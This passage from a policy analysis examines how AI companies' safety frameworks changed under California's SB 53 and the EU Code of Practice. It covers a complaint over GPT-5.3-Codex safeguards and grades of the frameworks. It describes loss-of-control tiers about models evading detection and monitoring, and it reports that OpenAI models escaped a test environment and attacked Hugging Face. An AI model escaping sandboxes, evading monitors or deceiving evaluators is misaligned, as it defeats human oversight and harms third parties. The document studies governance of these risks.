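Anthropic used this freedom within two months, releasing version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026 with a weaker pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, calls the change a "walk-back" and asks Anthropic to reverse it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach danger thresholds, according to the same assessment. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The argument for this condition is that a careful developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead.

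The institute's reviewers object that these changes are a "moving goalpost" and have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The objection is strong. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the greatest reason to cancel the pledge. The competitive pressure on Anthropic and the others was already well known when they made their pledges.

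Keeping voluntary policies separate from the California frameworks affected which promises the Attorney General could enforce. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model passes a certain threshold, but carries on when one does. The Attorney General can sue for a breach if the promise is in the developer's California framework, but he has no claim under that part of the Act if it is only in a voluntary policy.

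But SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from changing its pledge in advance. Even if the pledge had been in its legally required framework, the company could have removed it in February and complied with the Act by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic announced the FCF, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The word "quietly" is accurate because the Act requires companies to announce and explain such retreats but doesn't forbid them. Anthropic's announcement lists the subjects the FCF covers and mentions no pledge to pause, so the February change probably didn't require an amendment to the FCF.

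Keeping the RSP separate from the California framework has also made it easier for Anthropic to revise it often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of the RSP between September 2023 and May 2025, and five from February 2026 onwards. If the RSP had been the California framework, Anthropic would have had to decide each time whether the change was material.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers the RSP, although it is a voluntary policy, so Anthropic could face a penalty if it described safeguards there that it knew didn't exist. The Attorney General might also argue that the RSP is part of the framework whatever Anthropic calls it, because the Act defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic would reply that the Act lets a developer choose which document it publishes to comply. That seems reasonable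 if the FCF covers every required topic by itself.

### System cards as the first transparency reports

Developers mostly met the new duty to publish transparency reports by issuing system cards and model cards, as they had before the law. The first reports are therefore hard to recognise by their titles, and it is difficult to say which came first.

An early example is the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in the first week of February 2026. The card covers much more than catastrophic risk. It describes training that discourages the model from destroying a user's data, and warns that internet access exposes the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A user choosing a coding tool may find these details more useful than the catastrophic-risk summaries that SB 53 requires.

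Amazon's assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite is from January 2026, after the model had become generally available. Whether Amazon missed a deadline depends on facts that aren't public. If the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Amazon didn't have to report on it, and if it came out before 1 January, the duty hadn't yet begun. Amazon could also have published the required information elsewhere.

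Meta's first report raises a similar issue. The company announced its Muse Spark model and the results of its safety tests on 8 April 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, which would be 20 days late for a transparency report. But the 8 April announcement presents the report as published that day, so the later date may belong to a revised version. The announcement also summarised the tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks and for autonomy, and SB 53 requires only a summary for this part of the report.

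All these companies published substantial safety information close to a release, but a reader often can't tell which page is the legal report, when the company first posted it, or whether the model needed one.

### The first allegation of a breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex and came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

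OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, and SB 53 penalizes developers for such failures.

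OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so hadn't needed the safeguards. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card.

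Critics attacked both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement.

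OpenAI's case is weaker on the wording of its framework. It wrote the framework, and SB 53 would have let it amend the wording before the release. Instead, it explained the rule in the system card for the model in dispute, which made the explanation look like an excuse, even if OpenAI had always understood the rule that way. Still, a court might hesitate to penalise a breach of an unclear promise. The Act's good-faith defence wouldn't settle the matter, because it covers only statements.

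The evidence on autonomy is less one-sided. A high score on a benchmark of long tasks suggests autonomy, but OpenAI's framework may require more autonomy than such a score demonstrates. The company has no definitive test, so both sides are relying on judgement. A cautious developer would have applied the safeguards while it was unsure.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan that it chooses and can change, and to be honest about it. The dispute centered on a few words because the wording of a company's framework largely determines what the company can be punished for.

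The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No decision on the complaint is publicly known. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but accounts of that lawsuit focus on the attack on Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI relied on before May

The Preparedness Framework almost certainly served as OpenAI's first California framework, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. OpenAI isn't known to have named a framework when the law took effect, so the best evidence comes from this dispute. METR listed the Preparedness Framework as the company's safety policy, and the Midas Project treated it as legally binding. In a reply that said it complied with SB 53, OpenAI argued about what the framework meant but isn't reported to have disputed that it was binding.

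OpenAI had released that version in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), more than five months before SB 53 became law. It did not fully match the Act. The *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's thresholds are far lower, so an attack that killed 200 people could count as a catastrophe under the Act but would fall well below OpenAI's definition.

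OpenAI wrote that its safety measures also addressed many harms below its threshold, and a safeguard that stops a model from helping to build a biological weapon works however many people the weapon could harm. But a California framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, and for almost five months OpenAI's main public policy defined it with a much higher threshold than the Act does.

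### OpenAI's combined framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026, 147 days after SB 53 took effect and 66 days before the European Commission could enforce the EU's duties. OpenAI (2026) described it as a public document focused on specific regulatory obligations and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI therefore had one document for its legal obligations and a separate voluntary one.

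OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The FGF uses "systemic risks" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and it adopts California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. This mostly resolves the mismatch between SB 53 and the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, although the FGF mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

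For three kinds of risk, OpenAI sorts models into tiers:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help similar to public sources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Substantial help to small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
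| CBRN | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many methods of detection | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

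The fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring models in use than on testing them before release. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory too.

OpenAI's FGF covers both EU and California law, so it addresses mass manipulation of public opinion, an EU concern that SB 53 doesn't list. Because OpenAI names the whole FGF as its California framework, the Attorney General could try to enforce its promises about manipulation as well, but few of them are firm enough to enforce.

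The FGF is itself the legal framework in California, while in the EU it summarises a fuller document that only the AI Office has seen. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU Code.

OpenAI plans to treat reports on individual models similarly. It describes the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document under two names, but it publishes details in system cards. Because the Model Report is confidential, the system card serves as the transparency report for California.

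The FGF would have made the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex harder to bring. The complaint relied on a rule that linked a particular risk level to particular safeguards. In the FGF, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it chooses the mitigations "as appropriate" and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold. It is much harder for an outsider to show that a company's overall judgement was wrong than to check whether it applied a named safeguard.

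Some of the promises are more specific. OpenAI writes in its security section that it runs models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, "with restricted egress by default", meaning that it limits their outgoing connections. Within two months, in July, its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If the Attorney General argues that OpenAI broke its own framework, this promise would be an obvious one to cite.

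OpenAI could give at least two answers. The first is that the words "by default" allow for exceptions. The second is that the framework's risk-assessment rules cover only models deployed to outsiders and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight, so a model under test might fall outside them. The second answer isn't very convincing, because agents that break out of a test environment are plainly circumventing oversight, and SB 53 requires a framework to address the risks of internal use.

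OpenAI promises to review the FGF at least every 12 months, counted from the dates the California law and the EU Code took effect. The first review for California is therefore due by 1 January 2027, when the document will be seven months old. The company will record material changes, and its reasons for them, in a public log.

### How outside experts graded the frameworks

METR compared the twelve companies' policies in December 2025 but didn't grade them. It looked for common elements, such as *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a developer promises to take extra precautions. Every policy in the first version of METR's comparison, in August 2024, had used thresholds, so having them is only weak evidence that a framework is good.

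For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a questionnaire and collected public evidence on them up to 3 June, six days after OpenAI published the FGF. Seven experts then graded each company from A+ to F in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their scores. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks: how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process.

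| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall | A main criticism of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | Thresholds are qualitative |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Unclear who can halt a deployment independently of executives |
| Meta | C- | D+ | No mechanism for auditing compliance |
| xAI | D | F | Exceeding a threshold has no set consequence |
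| Z.ai | D- | D- | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No published framework |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No full framework |

The Future of Life Institute concluded that the published frameworks have "weak teeth". Companies had made them more complete, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. xAI's low grade suggests that numerical limits are not enough on their own. Its framework sets precise limits where Anthropic's gives descriptions, but one of those limits would allow a model to be dishonest almost half the time, and xAI reserves the right to release a model anyway.

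These grades reflect the panel's view of quality, so a company with a D may still comply fully with SB 53, and a B- doesn't protect a company from a penalty if it breaks a promise. The index also draws on voluntary policies, including Anthropic's RSP, so its grades aren't based only on documents the Attorney General can enforce. It doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon.

The reviewers are experts, but some work for causes that the result could affect. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's defence in February. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether any reviewer was unusually harsh. The specific criticisms are easier to verify than the letter grades, since anyone can read xAI's framework to see what happens when a model misses a limit.

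The companies without a framework aren't necessarily in breach either. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but it would need a California framework only if it also exceeded the compute threshold and the state's law applied to a developer based in China. Nobody has tested that second condition in court.

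## What the dates explain in the filings, and what they do not

Most companies that had to publish a California framework already had a safety policy online, so a filing made close to a deadline may have had little to do with that deadline. If the order of the laws shaped the filings, companies should have published shortly before each deadline, documents written for the later law should contain material that only the earlier law requires, and disclosure should have become fuller once regulators could seek penalties.

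### Did companies publish before the deadlines?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. The densest cluster of versions came before the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a voluntary deadline that no law required. Sixteen companies had promised at the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024, to publish a framework by then. Four more companies joined the promise later.

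| Deadline | What companies had to do | Frameworks published or revised in the 30 days before |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025, end of the Paris summit | Publish a framework, as promised at Seoul | Seven: Meta, Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) and Cohere |
| 2 August 2025, EU duties begin | Send a framework to the AI Office, if they had signed the Code | None |
| 1 January 2026, California's duties and penalties begin | Publish a framework | Two: Anthropic and xAI |
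| 2 August 2026, EU enforcement begins | Same EU duties, now with possible fines | Three: one from Naver and two from Anthropic |

Nvidia published six days after the Paris summit. More new public frameworks therefore appeared around the voluntary deadline than around any legal one, although fewer companies still lacked a framework by the time the laws applied. This is a better record than voluntary promises usually have. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that AI companies kept earlier pledges unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

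Signatories to the Code are asked to send their frameworks to the AI Office, not to publish them, so the lack of publications before August 2025 isn't evidence against an EU effect. California's deadline is a fairer test, and the result is mixed. Anthropic and xAI published documents that cited SB 53 in the last two weeks of December, so the deadline almost certainly explains their timing. But OpenAI didn't publish a document that cited the law until May.

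Two more documents came out in the months before EU enforcement: OpenAI's on 28 May 2026 and a new version of xAI's on 30 June. Their content links them to the EU more clearly than their dates do.

### Five topics before and after the laws

| Topic | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Earlier company policies | Later filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, and evading control | Biological or chemical threats in nearly all, loss of control in a few | Microsoft and Meta added loss of control |
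| Harmful manipulation | Signatories must assess it | Not mentioned | Nvidia's, and OpenAI's until April 2025 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI included it |
| Internal use of models | Model Reports must describe it | Frameworks must cover it, and the state receives confidential summaries | Some safeguards during development | Partial coverage |
| Incident reporting | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Not a standard element | OpenAI and xAI promised to meet legal deadlines |
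| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Developers must describe their use of it | Common, but often optional | Still optional in OpenAI's framework |

The risk categories are weak evidence of the laws' influence. In METR's December 2025 comparison, eleven of the twelve policies already covered biological or chemical threats, and most covered cyberattacks. Both the EU Code and SB 53 cover loss of control, so the additions by Microsoft and Meta don't show which law mattered, or whether the companies made them because models had become more capable.

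**Harmful manipulation** is a better test because only the EU asks developers to cover it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, but OpenAI dropped it from the April 2025 version. In May 2026, a related category appeared in the framework that OpenAI wrote for both California and the EU. The EU Code is the natural explanation, since California had no rule that could account for the addition.

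OpenAI set no risk tiers for manipulation, although the Code calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI's preference for monitoring models in use is reasonable for influence operations, because the damage they do depends heavily on their scale and coordination. But a developer can also set capability thresholds for manipulation, and Google DeepMind's framework already had them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI's confidential EU framework may contain tiers that the public summary leaves out.

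Other companies were also tentative. Anthropic introduced tiers for manipulation that it called "nascent" in March 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces. In June, xAI named manipulation as one of four main risks, but it was the only one without its own section. Amazon signed the Code too, but the only public version of its framework in Zhu's collection dates from February 2025 and doesn't include manipulation. The Code therefore seems to have led more companies to include manipulation without giving them a common way to assess it.

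**Internal use.** Some companies addressed internal use of their models before the laws required it. OpenAI's April 2025 policy required safeguards during development for models that reached its highest risk level, whether or not it planned to release them. The laws made the subject compulsory, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information developers should give. The paper suggests, for example, reporting how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

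Some of the most informative public disclosures appeared outside the frameworks. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model were on average four times as productive, and OpenAI disclosed that researchers used its coding tool Codex to debug the training of new Codex models. Neither law specifically requires companies to publish these facts. The internal-use summaries and Model Reports, the documents most likely to show the laws' effect, are confidential.

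The law's influence is easier to see in incident reporting. METR's list of nine elements common to company policies doesn't include reporting incidents to authorities, and CSIS finds that the duty appears in most of the legislation it examined but not necessarily in the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's 2026 framework describes how the company detects and investigates incidents and decides whether it must report them. xAI previously said it "may" notify authorities, but now says it "will" send them reports when the law requires it.

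These changes are modest because a promise to obey a reporting law adds little to the law itself. But a company needs a working process to meet a 15-day deadline, and OpenAI's description suggests it has built one. Both the EU and California require reports, so the texts don't show which law prompted the change.

Public commitments to outside evaluation weakened as the laws approached. OpenAI's 2023 policy promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. Zhu finds that the 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and that its twelve-item changelog did not mention the change. In August 2025, 18 days after the EU duties began, xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

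The legal texts also differ on whether developers need third-party evaluations. According to CSIS, California's legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The EU Code kept its own, with exceptions for models similar to others already considered safe and for companies that can't find suitable evaluators. OpenAI's combined framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input, so it doesn't show that the EU Code normally requires outside evaluation.

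### Did EU material reach the California filings?

In August 2025, METR (2025) released a free safety framework template based mainly on the EU Code. A November edition marked which passages came from the Code and which from SB 53. A company using the template for California could have included the EU's risk categories with almost no extra work.

xAI didn't import them at first. Its December 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control, quoted California's definition of catastrophic risk and had no category for harmful manipulation. The company had already signed the Code's safety chapter, and the EU's duties had applied for five months. If the earlier law had automatically shaped documents for the later one, this filing should have shown it.

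xAI added the EU material to its framework in June 2026, 33 days before EU enforcement. It reorganised the framework around the Code's four risks, cited the Code in footnotes and adopted its term "systemic risk". The upcoming enforcement date explains this timing better than the earlier date on which the EU rules took effect.

xAI's new text also closely resembled another company's. Two consecutive sentences on how it judges the risk that remains after safeguards are identical to sentences in OpenAI's framework, published 33 days earlier. In one of them, xAI says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its sections on the individual risks contain no tiers. xAI may have copied OpenAI, or both may have used a common source. Either way, similar wording in two filings doesn't prove that each company reached the same practice independently.

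The filings also show the influence of California's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to publish material changes to their compliance frameworks, with justifications, within 30 days. Zhu notes that Anthropic's wording follows SB 53 almost exactly.

### Did penalties bring fuller disclosure?

Zhu's study offers a rough way to check. He traced commitments between consecutive versions of the frameworks and counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, strength or consequences. He then asked whether a reader of the company's own account, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn what had changed and in which direction.

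Companies did not disclose 64% of material changes. That figure includes changes where the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. If those count as disclosed, the figure falls to 30%.

| | Revisions before 1 January 2026 | Revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes not fully identified in the company's account | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |
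| New commitments added | 52 | 121 |

The first row compares only three revisions with five, so the difference isn't good evidence that disclosure got worse. Language models also did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu. Some of the later revisions were to voluntary documents that companies kept separate from their legal filings, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Still, there is no sign that companies explained their changes better after California's penalties began.

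The documents did get fuller. The six revisions after the date added more than twice as many new commitments as the six before it, although Meta's revision alone accounts for 57 of the 121. This fits the Future of Life Institute's observation that companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines neared. But a company can add sections on new risks while weakening commitments it has already made.

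Microsoft cited regulation as its reason for loosening one commitment. It had voluntarily promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both require a yearly review.

xAI's June revision suggests another way penalties could reduce detail. The company removed its limits on answering dangerous biology and chemistry questions and on dishonesty, and replaced them with a general judgement about whether risks are acceptable. xAI hasn't said why, but a company facing penalties has a reason to avoid promises that a regulator can easily check.

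But xAI may have created a different legal problem. Its June changes removed the only numerical limits in its framework, which seems material. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes, but Zhu's September study found no published account of these.

The EU training summaries are the best evidence that penalties have an effect. OpenAI published its summaries months late before enforcement began and a day early afterwards, but the content didn't become more informative.

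### Other explanations for the filings

Similarities between the laws and company documents can mislead, because companies helped shape the laws. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same developers, academics and campaign groups helped draft or debate rules in several places. State bills with heavier duties failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice passed. Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would stop competitors from dropping safety commitments to gain an advantage.

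This explains why the laws require capability thresholds and security for model weights, which most company policies already included, and why many companies had to change so little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A framework that combined the best practice from every company would have scored 54%. A law that mostly required companies to write down and follow their existing approach could therefore leave large gaps.

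Lawfare argues that SB 53 also compels transparency from companies that had not followed best practices, and gives xAI as an example. The example is more convincing for reports on individual models than for frameworks, since xAI had already published a draft framework in February 2025.

The Seoul commitments explain why so many frameworks existed before either law applied, but not why Anthropic and xAI published documents naming SB 53 in December 2025, or why several companies later adopted an EU risk category. Mistral signed the commitments, but the Future of Life Institute still found no full public framework from it in 2026.

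More capable models explain some of the changes in spring 2026 better than the legal dates do. Meta announced its new framework on the same day as its Muse Spark model, and Google DeepMind revised its framework nine days later. Neither date was close to a legal deadline. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised security concerns in April, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let a US government centre test models before release, although no disclosure law required them to.

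Anthropic updated its compliance framework on 24 July 2026, nine days before the start of EU enforcement. In the changelog, it says it made the main change to match a new version of its voluntary policy from 8 July, and it attributes earlier revisions to changes in how it understood the threats. A company might not mention a legal motive, but the date alone isn't enough to assume one.

The security incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain most of the filings. Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all published their latest versions by 30 June, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The incidents explain later events much better, including the Commission's questions about them, California's lawsuit and OpenAI's request for a stricter law. Any framework revisions they prompted after September would fall outside Zhu's collection.

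### Did the dates change when companies released models?

There is little sign that developers timed their releases to avoid the new duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models just after the EU's August 2025 cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 three weeks before California's duties started, so it didn't need a transparency report there. But OpenAI had little to gain from avoiding the deadline because it was already publishing system cards, and it released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after the duties began. It also launched GPT-6 Astra 32 days after EU enforcement started.

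These examples count against a general rush to beat the deadlines, but they can't rule out delays, because companies rarely announce when they originally planned to release a model. A better test would compare the gap between each model's US and European releases before and after August 2025. It would also have to separate the effects of the AI Act from those of privacy rules, competition law and ordinary commercial decisions.

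US policy also complicates the comparison. On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Europeans therefore lost access seven weeks before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on either model.
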